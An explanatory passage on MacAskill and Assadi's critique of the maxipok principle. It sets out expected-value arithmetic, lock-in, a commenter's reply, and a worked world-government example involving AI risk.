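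Let P0 and P1 be the chances of avoiding catastrophe without and with this government, and let K0 and K1 be the average value of the future if people avoid it. The change in expected value is

(P1 − P0) × K0 + P1 × (K1 − K0)

If the original future is worth 100, the government changes the total by 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = −4. The first term comes from greater safety and the second from the change in the future's value. Maxipok counts only the gain in safety, so it still favours the government.

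According to MacAskill and Assadi, maxipok would be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value. The main thing people could do would then be to raise the chance of a good one. They consider three reasons to expect this:

- **Good societies might keep improving until they are nearly ideal.** But a dictator could refuse to hear moral arguments, precisely because they might change his mind.
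- **Value might have a ceiling.** A world of 100 billion happy, free people already seems excellent, and hardly anybody would risk it for a small chance of something better. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, so bad futures could still differ greatly from one another.
- **The best use of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary uses.** Even so, different groups could divide the resources between them. If one group used a third of them well and the rest wasted theirs, the future would have about a third of its possible value.

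Because lock-in is possible, they want people to also work on other decisions that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent, such as which rights digital minds should have or who controls resources in space.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, replies that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would probably destroy more than 90 per cent of the future's value, so they would count as existential catastrophes, which maxipok already covers. The commenter also says that the paper criticises a more precise rule than the one Bostrom proposed. If the commenter is right about most lock-ins, the two sides would usually recommend the same work, but they would still differ over a permanent loss of 5 per cent.

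That loss can be worth accepting when the risk is larger. Suppose a strong world government could remove a 10 per cent risk from AI, again with the loss of 5 per cent of the future's value. The future would be worth 90 on average without the government and 95 with it, out of a possible 100, so we would choose the government whether we used expected value or maxipok. The two rules lead to different choices only if the risk is below 5 per cent.
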